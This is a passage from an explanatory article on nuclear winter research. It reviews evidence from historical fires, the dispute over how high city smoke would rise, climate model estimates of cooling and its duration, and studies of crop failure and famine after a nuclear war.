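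### Evidence from real fires

The firestorm in Hamburg on 27 July 1943 is the best wartime evidence that a burning city can send smoke to the edge of the stratosphere. One later study estimated that the plume reached 9 to 12 kilometres. The fire covered about 10 square kilometres, peaked two to three hours after the bombing and lasted five or six hours. At Hiroshima, a photograph taken about three hours after the explosion shows a tall cloud of smoke, but estimates of its height are uncertain. Nobody measured how much soot either plume contained. Cities now have more plastics, more concrete and stricter fire codes than they did during the war, so it isn't clear whether a modern city would burn more or less fiercely.

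In the Flambeau, Euroka and Meteotron experiments, scientists burned plots of up to about 100,000 square metres, and the smoke often rose more than a kilometre. A city fire might cover a hundred times that area. The Research Council warned that plume height does not grow in proportion to the size of a fire, so these tests cannot show how high the smoke of a burning city would rise.

The Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991 seemed to offer a much larger test. In January, Sagan and Turco warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, smoke might reach the upper atmosphere and damage harvests in South Asia. The physicist Fred Singer, who debated Sagan on American television, expected the smoke to rise only about a kilometre and rain to wash it out within days. Retreating Iraqi troops then set more than 600 wells alight.

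Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke of the University of Washington flew through the smoke that spring and described it in Science in 1992. It absorbed 75 to 80 percent of the sunlight over parts of the Persian Gulf. But it stayed low, mostly within about 3 kilometres of the ground with a little reaching 6, and did not last long, and it probably had no significant effect on the global climate. Singer had underestimated the height but was right about the result. Sagan later listed his forecast among his mistakes.

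The Kuwait oil fires were a poor test of how high the smoke from a burning city would rise. Their heat came from hundreds of separate jets of burning oil scattered over the desert, and it never gathered into one column as it would in a firestorm. The fires did show that even a very large oil fire can produce far less soot than expected. Hobbs and Radke estimated that 4.6 million barrels of oil burned each day and gave off about 3,400 tons of soot, roughly 0.5 percent of the oil's weight. The 1990 review had assumed 6 percent. Oil that sprays from a well mixes with plenty of air and burns cleanly, whereas the Deepwater Horizon oil burned in pools and gave off 4 to 5 percent of its weight as soot. Burning storage tanks would probably be more like the pools.

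Recent wildfires provide the strongest evidence for self-lofting, which in 1983 was only a prediction. During the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020, storm clouds created by the heat carried smoke to about 14 kilometres. Satellites then tracked its rise to 30 kilometres between January and March. It rose that far even though only about 2.5 percent of it was soot. Smoke from Canadian forest fires had risen in much the same way, on a smaller scale, in 2017.

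The National Academies committee used the Australian fires to estimate what share of smoke reaches the stratosphere. Satellite data suggested that the fires gave off about 7.5 Tg of particles and that about 1.1 Tg, or 15 percent, reached the stratosphere. The committee's average was 28 percent because it took the ratio across the whole range of uncertainty, and the margin of error was almost as large as the average. Some of the Australian fires never produced storm clouds, so the share from the most intense ones was probably higher.

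This smoke did not cause a nuclear winter, but it contained very little soot. At 2.5 percent soot, 1.1 Tg of smoke contains less than 0.03 Tg of soot. Wildfires worldwide release an estimated 2 to 4 Tg of soot each year, and most of it stays in the troposphere.

### The Los Alamos dispute

The sharpest recent disagreement is about a much smaller war. In 2007 Toon, who co-wrote the TTAPS paper, and Alan Robock of Rutgers University led studies of a conflict in which India and Pakistan each detonate fifty 15-kiloton bombs over cities. They estimated that the fires would put about 5 Tg of soot into the upper troposphere, and that the soot would then rise into the stratosphere and cool the world for years. This is relevant to a full nuclear exchange because smoke estimates for both wars depend on how cities burn.

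Earlier studies had assumed how much soot would reach a given height. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory instead simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire through a district modelled on part of Atlanta, and the rise of the smoke. They then used the results in a climate model. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, but most of it stayed low enough for weather to remove it. Only about 0.2 Tg went higher, and the researchers concluded that a regional exchange would not cause a nuclear winter.

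They also ran their climate model with the 5 Tg of soot that Toon and Robock had assumed, placed 9 to 13 kilometres up, and got broadly the same climatic effects as the earlier studies. The two sides therefore agreed on the effects of that much soot at that height. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) explains that they disagreed about the source of the soot and the kind of fire a bomb would start.

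The similar totals of 3.7 and 5 Tg of soot correspond to very different amounts of burned fuel. The Los Alamos group deliberately assumed the worst case, in which all the carbon in the burning fuel turned into soot, so their 3.7 Tg could have come from less than 10 Tg of fuel. Toon and colleagues assumed in later work that each kilogram of fuel would give off 20 grams of soot, and at that rate 5 Tg requires 250 Tg of fuel. That is at least 25 times as much fuel, and burning more fuel produces more heat to lift the smoke.

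In a 2019 comment, Robock, Toon and others argued that the simulated district held too little fuel, that the wind was too strong for a firestorm, that the model left out the heat released when water vapour condenses, and that the simulation was too short. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner, Koo and colleagues responded to the criticism about fuel with new runs over a range of fuel loads. The heaviest load, several times Hamburg's, did produce a firestorm, but little of the soot rose high even then. They also replied that their surface wind of 2.4 metres per second was below the usual limit of 3.6 for a firestorm, and agreed that condensation needed more work.

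The new runs do not settle the question of fuel, because they still left out condensation, and that omission is the weakest part of the Los Alamos case. Tarshish and Romps found in 2022 that a firestorm's plume needs the heat released by condensation to reach the stratosphere, and concluded that nobody should use dry simulations to judge how high such a plume would rise. The complaint about duration also has some merit, since the fire in Hamburg took two or three hours to reach its peak.

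A third group, which included scientists from Livermore, modelled the same war and accounted for condensation. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) found that the effect on the climate depended on the intensity of the fires. It was negligible for weaker fires, with plumes 2 to 4 kilometres high, but grew as hotter fires put more smoke into the upper troposphere. So Los Alamos may well be right about thinly built districts, and Toon and Robock about dense ones.

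Toon and Robock's figure also depends on assumptions that the National Academies committee questioned. Their 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel is 2.6 times the average for burning buildings. Many climate studies also assume that every explosion would start a mass fire, which the committee considered unlikely. The committee added that if the Los Alamos group had used measured amounts of soot rather than the worst case, the effect on the climate would have been too small to detect. That is true of the fires the group simulated, but it does not show what would happen in a district with far more fuel and a taller plume.

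### Why the National Academies gave no estimate

Congress asked for an independent review in its defence legislation for 2021. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, sponsored the review, and the National Academies published it in June 2025. In the first phase, the committee examined classified computer models of the particles that explosions and fires would release. In the second, it reviewed the published science, from the choice of targets to the effects on society. Radioactive fallout was outside its remit.

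The committee proposed four wars for future studies:

- a large exchange between major nuclear powers, with 2,000 warheads
- a moderate exchange, with 400 warheads
- a war between regional nuclear powers, with 150 warheads
- a single explosion

The largest scenario has about a fifth as many explosions as the TTAPS baseline. The committee noted that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than today's arsenals would allow, and that some had assumed a country would fire its whole arsenal. It thought a country was more likely to fire about half. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, committee members wanted future studies to cover the range of results that could plausibly occur, instead of concentrating on the extremes.

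The four scenarios were meant as common starting points, so that different groups could model the same war and compare results. The committee did no quantitative modelling and did not say how much smoke any of these wars would produce. The National Academies treated their outcomes as beyond the scope of the study.

An estimate would have been difficult anyway, because uncertainty accumulates at each step from the explosion to the climate. The National Academies committee found that it was especially large for the fires and their smoke. There is little reliable information on how much fuel the world's cities contain. Collapsed buildings might smother a fire or smoulder and restart it, and a second explosion nearby might put out the fires from the first or spread them. Nobody knows how much of the smoke would be soot and how much would be paler organic material, which affects how high sunlight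 lifts it and how long it stays up.

Research could close some of these gaps. The committee recommended better maps of the fuel in cities, measurements of smoke from burning buildings, and projects in which several groups run their models with the same inputs. It also wanted climate modellers to test a range of soot amounts and starting heights. Since 2007, studies of a war between the United States and Russia have often used a single figure, 150 Tg of soot, well above the central estimate TTAPS gave in 1990 for the much larger arsenals of the Cold War.

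## How cold would it get, and for how long?

Scientists use climate models to estimate how much cooling a given amount of smoke would cause. The first calculation, in 1983, modelled a single column of air on a planet without oceans and gave an average drop of about 35°C. When modellers added oceans, winds and seasons, the estimate for northern land in summer fell to roughly 10 to 20°C. In recent models, the smoke rises much higher. With 150 Tg of soot, they give cooling of 20°C or more over much of North America and Eurasia, lasting years instead of months.

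### Oceans, winds and seasons

A general circulation model divides the atmosphere into thousands of boxes, stacked in layers over a grid that covers the globe. It calculates the temperature, wind and moisture in each box and the movement of air and heat between neighbouring boxes, then repeats the calculation for each time step over the simulated weeks or years.

Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran the first such model of a nuclear winter at the Soviet Academy of Sciences in Moscow in 1983, using the smoke from the TTAPS cases. According to Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, Aleksandrov and Stenchikov found that the continents would cool a great deal even with oceans to warm them.

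Covey, Schneider and Thompson reached a similar result in *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war* (1984), using a model from the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). They placed smoke with an optical depth of 3, enough to absorb 95 percent of the light from an overhead Sun, above the northern mid-latitudes and kept it there for one to three weeks. They found that temperatures in the continental interiors could drop well below freezing within days, whatever the season.

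Both groups fixed the smoke in a band around the globe, so wind could not carry it away or rain wash it out. Yet the hot, smoky air changed the simulated winds so much that real smoke would have spread far beyond the band. Levi and Rothman described a run for April in which the circulations that normally keep northern and southern air apart merged, which would have let smoke into the southern hemisphere. The circulations did not merge in a run for January.

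The sea moderates the cooling because it holds so much heat. If smoke cut the sunlight reaching the sea by 100 watts per square metre, and wind and waves kept the top 50 metres of water mixed, that layer would cool by only about 1.3°C in a month. Soil conducts heat poorly, so most of the heat lost on land comes from a thin surface layer, which cools within days. Air from the sea then brings some warmth to the continents. Thompson, Ramaswamy and Covey (1987), in *Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War Aerosols in General Circulation Model Simulations*, noted that single-column models gave a drop of 30 to 40°C for smoke that cooled mid-latitude land by 15 to 20°C in their three-dimensional model.

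Smoke would cool the land more in summer than in winter because there is more sunlight to block. In July, land between 30 and 60 degrees north normally absorbs about 260 watts per square metre. When Thompson and colleagues simulated adding 60 Tg of smoke and assumed that none of it would rain out, the figure fell to between 60 and 110 watts. In winter, the simulations that Turco and colleagues reviewed in 1990 showed cooling of only several degrees. A simulated war in spring cooled the land almost as much as one in summer, and was more likely to bring frost because the land was colder to begin with.

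### Smoke that lifts itself

The next models simulated how the smoke would move. In 1984 MacCracken and Walton at Livermore simulated the release of 150 Tg of smoke at five points, two in the United States, one in Europe and two in the Soviet Union. In a July run, the ground under the smoke cooled by as much as 30 to 35°C, while temperatures hardly changed across large parts of the world. After about a month, the smoke had spread almost as evenly as if it had covered the hemisphere from the start. With a tenth as much smoke, only a few places cooled, and by just a few degrees.

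The Livermore model had only two layers in the troposphere, too few to show in any detail how smoke might rise. Robert Malone and his colleagues at Los Alamos used a model with 20 layers and found that sunlight could lift the smoke out of reach of the rain. This self-lofting continues as long as the smoke absorbs enough sunlight to keep the air containing it warmer, and therefore lighter, than the surrounding air.

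Malone's group simulated 170 Tg of smoke that started between 2 and 5 kilometres up. To isolate the effect of sunlight, they compared this dark smoke with imaginary transparent smoke that absorbed no light. In July, some of the dark smoke rose to between 15 and 25 kilometres within three weeks, and ten times as much dark smoke as transparent smoke remained in the air. In January, when the Sun was weaker, three times as much remained. Thompson and colleagues made a similar comparison with NCAR's model, without rain. After 15 days, about 30 percent of the dark smoke was above 10 kilometres, compared with 6 percent of the transparent smoke.

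Self-lofting also changes the air below the smoke. With warm smoke above cold ground, air from below can no longer rise very far. The layer in which weather happens becomes shallower, and rain does not wash out the smoke above it, even if that smoke has not reached the normal height of the stratosphere. TTAPS gave physical reasons to expect this, but its model was a single column of air and could not simulate it.

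The sea, winds and rain would make the first weeks milder than the 1983 calculation had suggested, but self-lofting meant that some of the smoke could stay in the air much longer.

### Nuclear autumn

The label "nuclear autumn" comes from *Nuclear winter reappraised*, a Foreign Affairs article by Thompson and Schneider (1986). Both had worked on the 1984 study that found freezing continental interiors, so they were revising their own result. They now assumed that the smoke started out evenly mixed with the lowest 7 kilometres of air. Because air is densest near the ground, half of the smoke started below 2.8 kilometres, lower than in any other common scheme.

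The following year, Thompson and colleagues published detailed temperatures from NCAR's model, both for smoke at those heights and for smoke that reached 10 kilometres. They assumed a July war and 180 Tg of smoke, as in the Research Council's baseline. The table gives the average cooling of the land from day 5 to day 15.

| Latitude | Smoke starts below 7 km | Smoke starts below 10 km |
|---|---|---|
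| 50 to 70 degrees north | 12.9°C | 14.2°C |
| 30 to 50 degrees north | 10.0°C | 13.2°C |
| 10 to 30 degrees north | 3.9°C | 8.5°C |

A drop of 10 degrees from a normal summer temperature of about 25°C would leave 15°C, typical of a mild autumn day in much of the United States or Europe.

An earlier version of the same model had given a drop of 19°C between 30 and 50 degrees north. Rain accounted for about five degrees of the difference between the two versions. By day 15, it had removed 71 percent of the smoke that started below 7 kilometres and half of that below 10. Another four degrees came from including the small amount of infrared radiation that smoke absorbs and sends back down, which the earlier version had ignored.

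The correction for infrared is physically sound. The correction for rain is less certain, because the model assumed that every smoke particle readily took up water, and fresh soot often repels it. If rain removed less smoke, more would stay up, but that smoke would also send more infrared down. With infrared included, the model's temperature drop was only 12.9°C even when rain removed no smoke, so water-repellent soot would put the cooling somewhere between 10 and 13°C.

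*Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (Turco, 1986) reprinted the main findings of an international review by the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE). The committee expected a large war between spring and early autumn to lower average summer temperatures in the northern mid-latitudes to those of autumn or early winter for weeks. Under dense patches of smoke, continental areas might cool by 20 to 40°C within a few days. People could therefore call the same forecast an autumn or a winter, depending on whether they looked at the average or at the coldest places.

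NCAR's runs are good evidence that the first month would be less cold than TTAPS had calculated, but they could not show what the following summer would be like. The model was set permanently in July, with the sea held at its normal temperature for that month. Its atmosphere ended at about 30 kilometres, and Thompson and colleagues warned that it probably removed smoke from the stratosphere too quickly. According to the SCOPE review, smoke in the stabilised upper air might remain for a year or more and cool the whole world by several degrees.

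### The TTAPS authors revise their estimate

By 1990 Turco and colleagues had compared more than 20 climate studies and concluded that the most likely amounts of soot from a full exchange in midsummer would cool land in the northern mid-latitudes by an average of 10 to 20°C. Some places would cool by as much as 35°C, and some would freeze. The following July results come from the newest three-dimensional model runs and are averages for latitudes 30 to 70 degrees north over the coldest five days or so.

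| Optical depth, counting absorption only | Average cooling of the land |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 5°C |
| 1 | About 13°C |
| 3 | About 22°C |

Ten times the optical depth gave only about four times the cooling, because once smoke has blocked most of the sunlight, little is left for more smoke to block. Large errors in the estimated amount of smoke therefore cause smaller errors in the predicted temperature when there is plenty of smoke, but the amount matters a great deal when there is little.

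The group wrote that the predicted effects had changed little since 1983. That is true if one compares the new range with the 10 to 25°C they gave as their original result after allowing for oceans, but much less so with the 35°C the public had heard about. The newer models gave milder cooling for the same smoke, but the group's higher estimate of the optical depth partly offset this.

Different models gave fairly similar results when modellers used the same smoke in each. NCAR and Livermore both simulated 150 Tg of smoke in July with no rain. Between 30 and 70 degrees north, the air just above the land cooled by 11.9°C in NCAR's model and 13.7°C in Livermore's, while the ground cooled by 15.6 and 18.7°C. The difference between air and ground temperatures was therefore larger than the difference between models, and many studies had not made clear which temperature they reported.

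Wildfires provide a limited check on these figures. In September 1987, smoke from fires in Oregon and California filled the Klamath River valley for three weeks, and daytime temperatures fell as much as 20°C below normal. Nights were hardly colder than usual, so the 24-hour average fell by perhaps half as much. Smoke from Canadian fires in 1982 had cooled days in the north-central United States by 1.5 to 4°C. These cases confirm that smoke can quickly chill the ground beneath it, but they don't show how a whole continent would respond, because warm air can flow into a valley from outside the smoke.

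The review's long-term estimates were more tentative. In the simulations, smoke that rain didn't remove in the first weeks stayed in the air for about a year and spread over most of the southern hemisphere. Rough calculations put the cooling of the ocean surface at 2 to 6°C, which would make the second summer cold as well. Australia might be 2 to 4°C colder, with about half its normal rain.

### A decade instead of a year

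Few people worked on the problem in the 1990s. Stenchikov, who had run the first three-dimensional model in Moscow, later returned to it with two colleagues at Rutgers University. Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007), in *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*, used NASA's ModelE, which simulated the atmosphere up to 80 kilometres. They found that 150 Tg of smoke would still cause a nuclear winter, and that the winter would last longer than anyone had thought because the smoke rose into the middle and upper stratosphere.

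According to Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, the first nuclear winter study to combine full models of the ocean and atmosphere was also the first to run for ten years. He reports that, in the simulation, much of the main farmland of the United States, Europe, Russia and China cooled by about 20°C for the first two summers, and parts of Russia cooled by 35°C. A decade later, the cooling was still about half as large.

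Coupe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2019 with a more detailed model, WACCM4. They assumed a war with 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each, or 440 megatons in total. This was less than a tenth of the yield in the TTAPS baseline, but the warheads struck urban areas. The soot entered the air over the United States and Russia during one week in May, at heights of roughly 9 to 13 kilometres. It covered most of the northern hemisphere after a week, reached the southern hemisphere after two, and eventually rose as high as 80 kilometres.

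| | ModelE | WACCM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the atmosphere in the model | 80 km | 140 km |
| Soot particles | Fixed size | Stick together and grow |
| Light absorbed by each gram of soot | 2.0 square metres | 5.5 square metres |
| Time for the soot to fall to 37 percent | 4.6 years | 3.5 years |
| Soot left after ten years | 19 Tg | Less than 2 Tg |
| Greatest loss of rain worldwide | 47 percent | 58 percent |

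In both models, the world was about 9°C colder after a year. That average includes the oceans, so it is not comparable with the 35°C drop estimated in 1983 for land alone. In North America and Eurasia, temperatures were at least 20°C lower for up to three summers. This drop is much smaller than the 1983 estimate but at the upper end of the 1990 range.

The second summer was among the coldest. Average temperatures were below freezing as far south as northern Texas, Arkansas and Missouri. At one location in Iowa, the nightly minimum rose above freezing only once in the first two years. Winters changed less. During the first two, parts of Scandinavia and the Arctic were warmer than usual, though still below freezing. The hot smoke strengthened the westerly winds around the pole, which drew mild Atlantic air northwards.

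It was also less dark than TTAPS had calculated. During the first six months, an average of 30 to 40 percent of normal sunlight reached the ground worldwide, compared with a few percent across the northern hemisphere in the 1983 baseline. But in WACCM4 the light stayed below 40 percent for three years and took about ten years to return to normal.

Over such a long time, the ocean protects the land less. A sea that cools by one degree in a month can lose much more heat in two years, and the global temperature in the models took about two years to reach its lowest point. The sea then slows the recovery, because sunlight has to warm the water again and the spreading sea ice reflects some of the light. In WACCM4, the world stayed 0.5 to 1°C colder than before the war for up to 15 years, which was several years longer than the sky took to clear.

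### Differences between models and differences in smoke

Some of the changes since 1983 came from better climate models and others from different assumptions about the smoke. The table separates the two, where possible using comparisons in which modellers changed one thing at a time. Temperatures are for mid-latitude land in July unless otherwise noted.

| Change | Where the difference comes from | Effect |
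|---|---|---|
| Add oceans and winds to a single column of air | Climate model | Cooling falls from 30–40°C to 15–20°C |
| Let rain remove smoke | Climate model | Cooling falls from 19 to 14°C if smoke absorbs no infrared, or from 13 to 10°C if it does |
| Let smoke absorb infrared | Climate model | Cooling falls from 14 to 10°C |
| Use Livermore's model instead of NCAR's | Climate model | Cooling of the air rises from 12 to 14°C |
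| Let soot particles stick together | Climate model | Time for soot to fall to 37 percent drops from 4.6 to 3.5 years |
| Start the smoke below 10 km instead of below 7 km | Smoke | Cooling rises from 10 to 13°C |
| Use the darkest plausible smoke instead of the lightest | Smoke | Cooling rises by 4–6°C |
| Raise the optical depth from 0.3 to 3 | Smoke | Cooling rises from 5 to 22°C |
| Start all the soot at 9–13 km and follow it far above 30 km | Both | Smoke stays for several years instead of about one |

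Once a model includes oceans, rain and infrared radiation, the amount of smoke has the largest effect on how cold the first summer would be. It is harder to explain why the smoke lasts longer in modern models. This is partly because the physics has improved, since a model whose atmosphere stops at 30 kilometres cannot simulate smoke rising to 80. But the modern runs also began with all 150 Tg of smoke above most of the weather, whereas the 1980s runs released much of their smoke lower down, where rain could remove it. In ModelE, rain also removed no soot for the first 24 hours. If most of the smoke from real fires stayed below 5 kilometres, much less soot would stay aloft for years in a modern model.

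The close agreement between ModelE and WACCM4 is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because two differences between the models roughly cancelled out. Soot in ModelE absorbed little more than a third as much light per gram as soot in WACCM4, which should have caused less cooling, but ModelE's climate responded more strongly to a given loss of sunlight. Coupe and colleagues noted both differences, and described the simulated war as "a near worst case scenario".

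These models also treated the soot as pure carbon. Real smoke also contains oily organic material, and Pausata and colleagues found in a 2016 study of a smaller war that this made the particles grow and fall out of the stratosphere sooner. A full exchange that produced 150 Tg of soot might therefore bring a first summer as cold as in these models, but the recovery might begin earlier.

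## Would the survivors have starved?

A summer 10°C colder than normal would feel like autumn to people in Kansas or Ukraine, but would leave them with almost no grain. In 1985 the second volume of the SCOPE review concluded that hunger could kill far more people than the explosions, including many in countries that no warhead hit. One of its chapters, *Integration of Effects on Human Populations* (Harwell and Harwell, 1985), predicted that few people would die of the cold itself as long as they had warm clothes and fuel, and that failed harvests were the greater danger.

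### Why crops fail before the ground freezes

Grain has to ripen between the last frost of spring and the first frost of autumn. Cooling shortens that season at both ends and slows the plants' growth. Harwell and Cropper (1985), in *Potential Effects of Nuclear War on Agricultural Productivity*, compared American weather records and found that each degree Celsius of cooling shortens the frost-free season by about 10 days. In a simulation of wheat growing in western Canada, each degree shortened the season by 7 to 10 days and added 3 to 6 days to the time the wheat took to ripen. Three degrees of cooling would therefore reduce the margin between the length of the season and the time the wheat needs by 30 to 48 days.

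Canadian wheat already grows in nearly the coldest climate it can tolerate. The National Academy of Sciences had expected one degree of cooling to end commercial wheat growing in Canada, but the simulation gave a different result.

| Cooling over the growing season | Area where wheat still ripens | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 88 percent of normal | 112 percent of normal |
| 2°C | 28 percent | 45 percent |
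| 3°C | None | None |

The harvest rose with the first degree of cooling because cooler fields lose less water, and drought limits yields in much of the region. Another two degrees wiped it out. The Academy was probably wrong about the first degree, but right that Canadian wheat can tolerate very little cooling. The simulated farms were also well supplied, and the figures in the table are for normal rainfall. With a quarter less rain and no cooling, the harvest fell to 58 percent.

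The timing of the cooling matters as much as the amount. Harwell and Cropper reported a test in which a passing smoke cloud cooled the region by 5°C in the first month, 3°C in the second and 1°C in the third. The wheat harvest was normal if the cold began in April, but there was none if it began in June.

A single cold night can also ruin a crop. Young spring wheat survives about −9°C, but a degree or two of frost while it is flowering destroys the grain. Rice can fail without a frost, because a night between 10 and 15°C at the wrong stage of growth can leave the plants alive but without grain. In the 1980s, rice supplied more than half the food energy of over a billion people.

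Dim light also harms crops. At about a tenth of normal daylight, most crops use as much energy as they make, and they eventually starve. Smaller losses can matter too, because a crop needs a certain number of hours of daylight to ripen. In the Canadian simulation, cutting sunlight and day length by 11 percent in June, and by less in the next two months, reduced the wheat crop by 6 percent. A cut twice as large in June, again followed by smaller cuts, reduced it by 98 percent. Neither scenario had much effect on barley.

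Further south, the main worry was a lack of rain. The summer monsoon depends on the land being warmer than the sea, and smoke would cool the land much more than the sea. Cropper and Harwell (1985), in *Food Availability After Nuclear War*, thought the Indian monsoon might largely fail even after a relatively small drop in temperature.

Farms would also lose fuel, fertiliser and similar supplies, whatever happened to the climate. Kenya imported all its crude oil and nitrogen fertiliser, and Japan produced less than 1 percent of the crude oil it used. Cropper and Harwell estimated that Soviet wheat yields could fall by a third or more without such supplies. In poorer countries, hungry families might eat the animals that pulled their ploughs, which would reduce the next harvest.

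### The year without a summer

Tambora's eruption in 1815 cooled the world by only about one degree, but the effect was much larger in some places. In New Haven, Connecticut, June 1816 was about 3°C colder than normal.

Even so, according to Harwell and Cropper, the daily average temperature in New England never fell below 11°C that June. The damage came from brief frosts between warm spells. The first, in early June, killed most of the crops that had come up in May. Farmers replanted, and a July frost killed much of the new growth. Another frost in late August ended the season about two weeks early. Maize suffered most and wheat less, while dry weather halved the hay crop. Prices of grain, potatoes and hay rose two- to sixfold, but meat became much cheaper because farmers slaughtered animals they could not feed.

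After the bad summer of 1816, there were no reports of famine in the affected parts of North America, which had enough food and working markets. People did starve in parts of Switzerland and France, where the Napoleonic Wars had only just ended. A country recovering from a nuclear war would have been much closer to the European case. But this was a single bad summer, and other regions still had food to sell, so it can't show how many people would die after several bad years everywhere.

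### Counting the food in store

SCOPE's famine estimates came from a two-year project. *Nuclear Famine* (Harwell and Harwell, 1986) reports that about 100 physical and atmospheric scientists and another 200 specialists in agriculture and ecology took part, from more than 30 countries. They could not say how cold any particular country would become, so Cropper and Harwell asked how long each country could feed its people with no harvest for a year and no imports.

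One study examined 15 countries with about 63 percent of the world's population in detail, and 120 others more simply. It assumed that a person needs at least 2,000 kilocalories a day, 1,500 of them from grain, and that nobody would feed grain to animals. It also assumed that in countries under attack, the explosions would destroy the same share of the food as of the population. Food stores depended on the date of the war, since a country has the most grain just after a harvest and the least just before one.

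India, which they assumed nobody would bomb, is a good example. In 1980 it harvested 140.5 million tons of grain and still had 10.8 million tons left when the next harvest came in. A kilogram of grain contains about 3,420 kilocalories, and one person would need 547,500 kilocalories from grain in a year:

people fed for a year = 10.8 billion kg × 3,420 ÷ 547,500 = about 67 million

The leftover grain could have fed about a tenth of India's 685 million people for a year. The same arithmetic would apply if part of the next harvest survived.

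| Share of a normal harvest | Grain, including leftover stores | People it could feed for a year | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 151 million tons | All | None |
| 75 percent | 116 million tons | All | None |
| 50 percent | 81 million tons | 506 million | 179 million |
| 25 percent | 46 million tons | 287 million | 398 million |
| None | 11 million tons | 67 million | 618 million |

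On these figures India could lose about 30 percent of one harvest without anyone starving, but only about 22 percent of the next, because its stores would be gone. In practice the margin would be smaller, because people don't eat the whole harvest. The 1980 harvest contained over 1,900 kilocalories per person per day, but the average Indian diet in the late 1970s included only 1,233 kilocalories of grain. Farmers keep some grain for seed, and more is lost in milling, spoils or goes to animals. Cropper and Harwell's country tables give 53 million people fed from leftover stores, compared with 67 million in this calculation.

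The calculation also assumes rationing that no government would be likely to achieve. To keep the most people alive for a year, officials would have to refuse food from the first day to everyone who was going to starve anyway. Cropper and Harwell calculated that the leftover stores could keep 82 million people alive at the normal Indian grain ration of 1,233 kilocalories, but only 56 million if everyone ate that ration for two weeks before the strict rationing began.

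The same method gave very different results elsewhere. The figures below are the number of days the grain stores would feed everyone who survived the explosions.

| Country | Stores just before a harvest | Stores at a middling level |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 988 days | 1,935 days |
| United States | 579 | 1,290 |
| Australia | 566 | 1,211 |
| Soviet Union | 98 | 622 |
| China | 86 | 274 |
| Brazil | 17 | 233 |
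| Japan | 153 | 201 |
| Nigeria | 25 | 137 |
| India | 28 | 113 |
| Indonesia | 37 | 67 |

Most of the countries with the largest food stores were exporters that Cropper and Harwell considered possible targets. American survivors might have had enough grain for over three years, but the Office of Technology Assessment had pointed out that it would still have to be transported. If a whole year's harvest had failed, India, Nigeria and Indonesia could each have lost most of their people without being attacked.

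Harwell and Harwell also estimated how many people the 15 countries could feed in later years, once stored food had run out. Without imports of food, fuel and fertiliser, but with a normal climate, farms could support 60 to 130 percent of the pre-war population. The figure can exceed 100 percent because people would eat grain that normally goes to animals. With 1 to 5°C of cooling and 10 to 50 percent less rain, farms could support 30 to 80 percent. If the same was true of the rest of the world, 0.9 to 3.3 billion of its 4.7 billion people would not have had enough food. The published estimate was a loss of "about one to a few billion humans", not counting deaths from the explosions or from hunger in the first year.

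These numbers are better evidence of how much the world depended on each harvest than of how many people would have died. SCOPE did not predict that every country would lose a year's crops. Indonesia, for example, grows food all year and is surrounded by warm sea, so a complete crop failure was much less likely there than in Canada. Brazil had about 33 million hectares of food crops and 14 million of sugar cane and export crops, and could have switched some of the 14 million to food if the weather allowed.

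Unequal distribution of food would have raised the death toll. Harwell and Harwell noted that about 3 million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, although only around 10 percent of the rice was missing. Many could not afford what remained. A death estimate that assumes food is shared perfectly is therefore likely to be too low for any given harvest.

### Why a milder autumn was little comfort

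In the "nuclear autumn" results, land in the northern mid-latitudes still cooled by about 10°C in July, more than three times what Canadian wheat could stand. American soybeans were hardier, but in a simulation by the crop scientist Thomas Sinclair they lost 30 to 55 percent of their yield at 4°C of cooling and produced no crop at 6°C. SCOPE's *Executive Summary* said that many of the physical scientists' unresolved disputes mattered less because even their lower estimates could be devastating to agriculture.

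This argument is strong for a summer war that put a lot of smoke into the air. Whether temperatures fell by 10 or 20°C would have mattered a great deal to people without heating, but very little to a wheat crop, since either drop could have ruined it. But if most of the smoke had rained out within days and the season's cooling had stayed below 1°C, many northern farmers could have had a harvest, provided they could still get fuel.

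The survivors' food supply would also have depended on how long the smoke lasted, which was disputed. A war in October would have come after the northern harvest, when stores were full. If the air had then cleared by spring, the survivors would have lost much less food than after a war in June. In recent climate models, soot stays up for years, so waiting for the next growing season would not have helped.

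### A modern estimate

The best-known recent estimate, *Global Food Insecurity and Famine from Reduced Crop, Marine Fishery and Livestock Production* (2022), makes the same kind of calculation for those longer winters. Xia, Robock and colleagues fed the results of a climate model into models of fisheries and of four major crops: maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. The five smaller of their six scenarios represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest is the war between the United States and Russia that Coupe and colleagues had modelled.

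| Soot | Weapons | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 1.4 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 5.3 billion |

With 5 Tg of soot, the four crops supplied an average of 7 percent fewer calories over the first five years. With 47 Tg the loss reached about 50 percent, and with 150 Tg it was around 90 percent in the third and fourth years. The death toll in the largest case was about four fifths of the study's 2010 population of 6.7 billion.

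The method resembles SCOPE's in important ways. Xia and colleagues assume that countries stop trading food and that each one gives as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day, while everybody else starves. For the totals in the table, they also assume that people eat half of the grain that would have gone to livestock, and animals eat the rest. Eating more of that grain would save some lives, as would wasting less food at home. The study leaves out changes in farming that could also help, such as planting hardier crops. But it also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, and perfect rationing is as unlikely now as it was in 1985.

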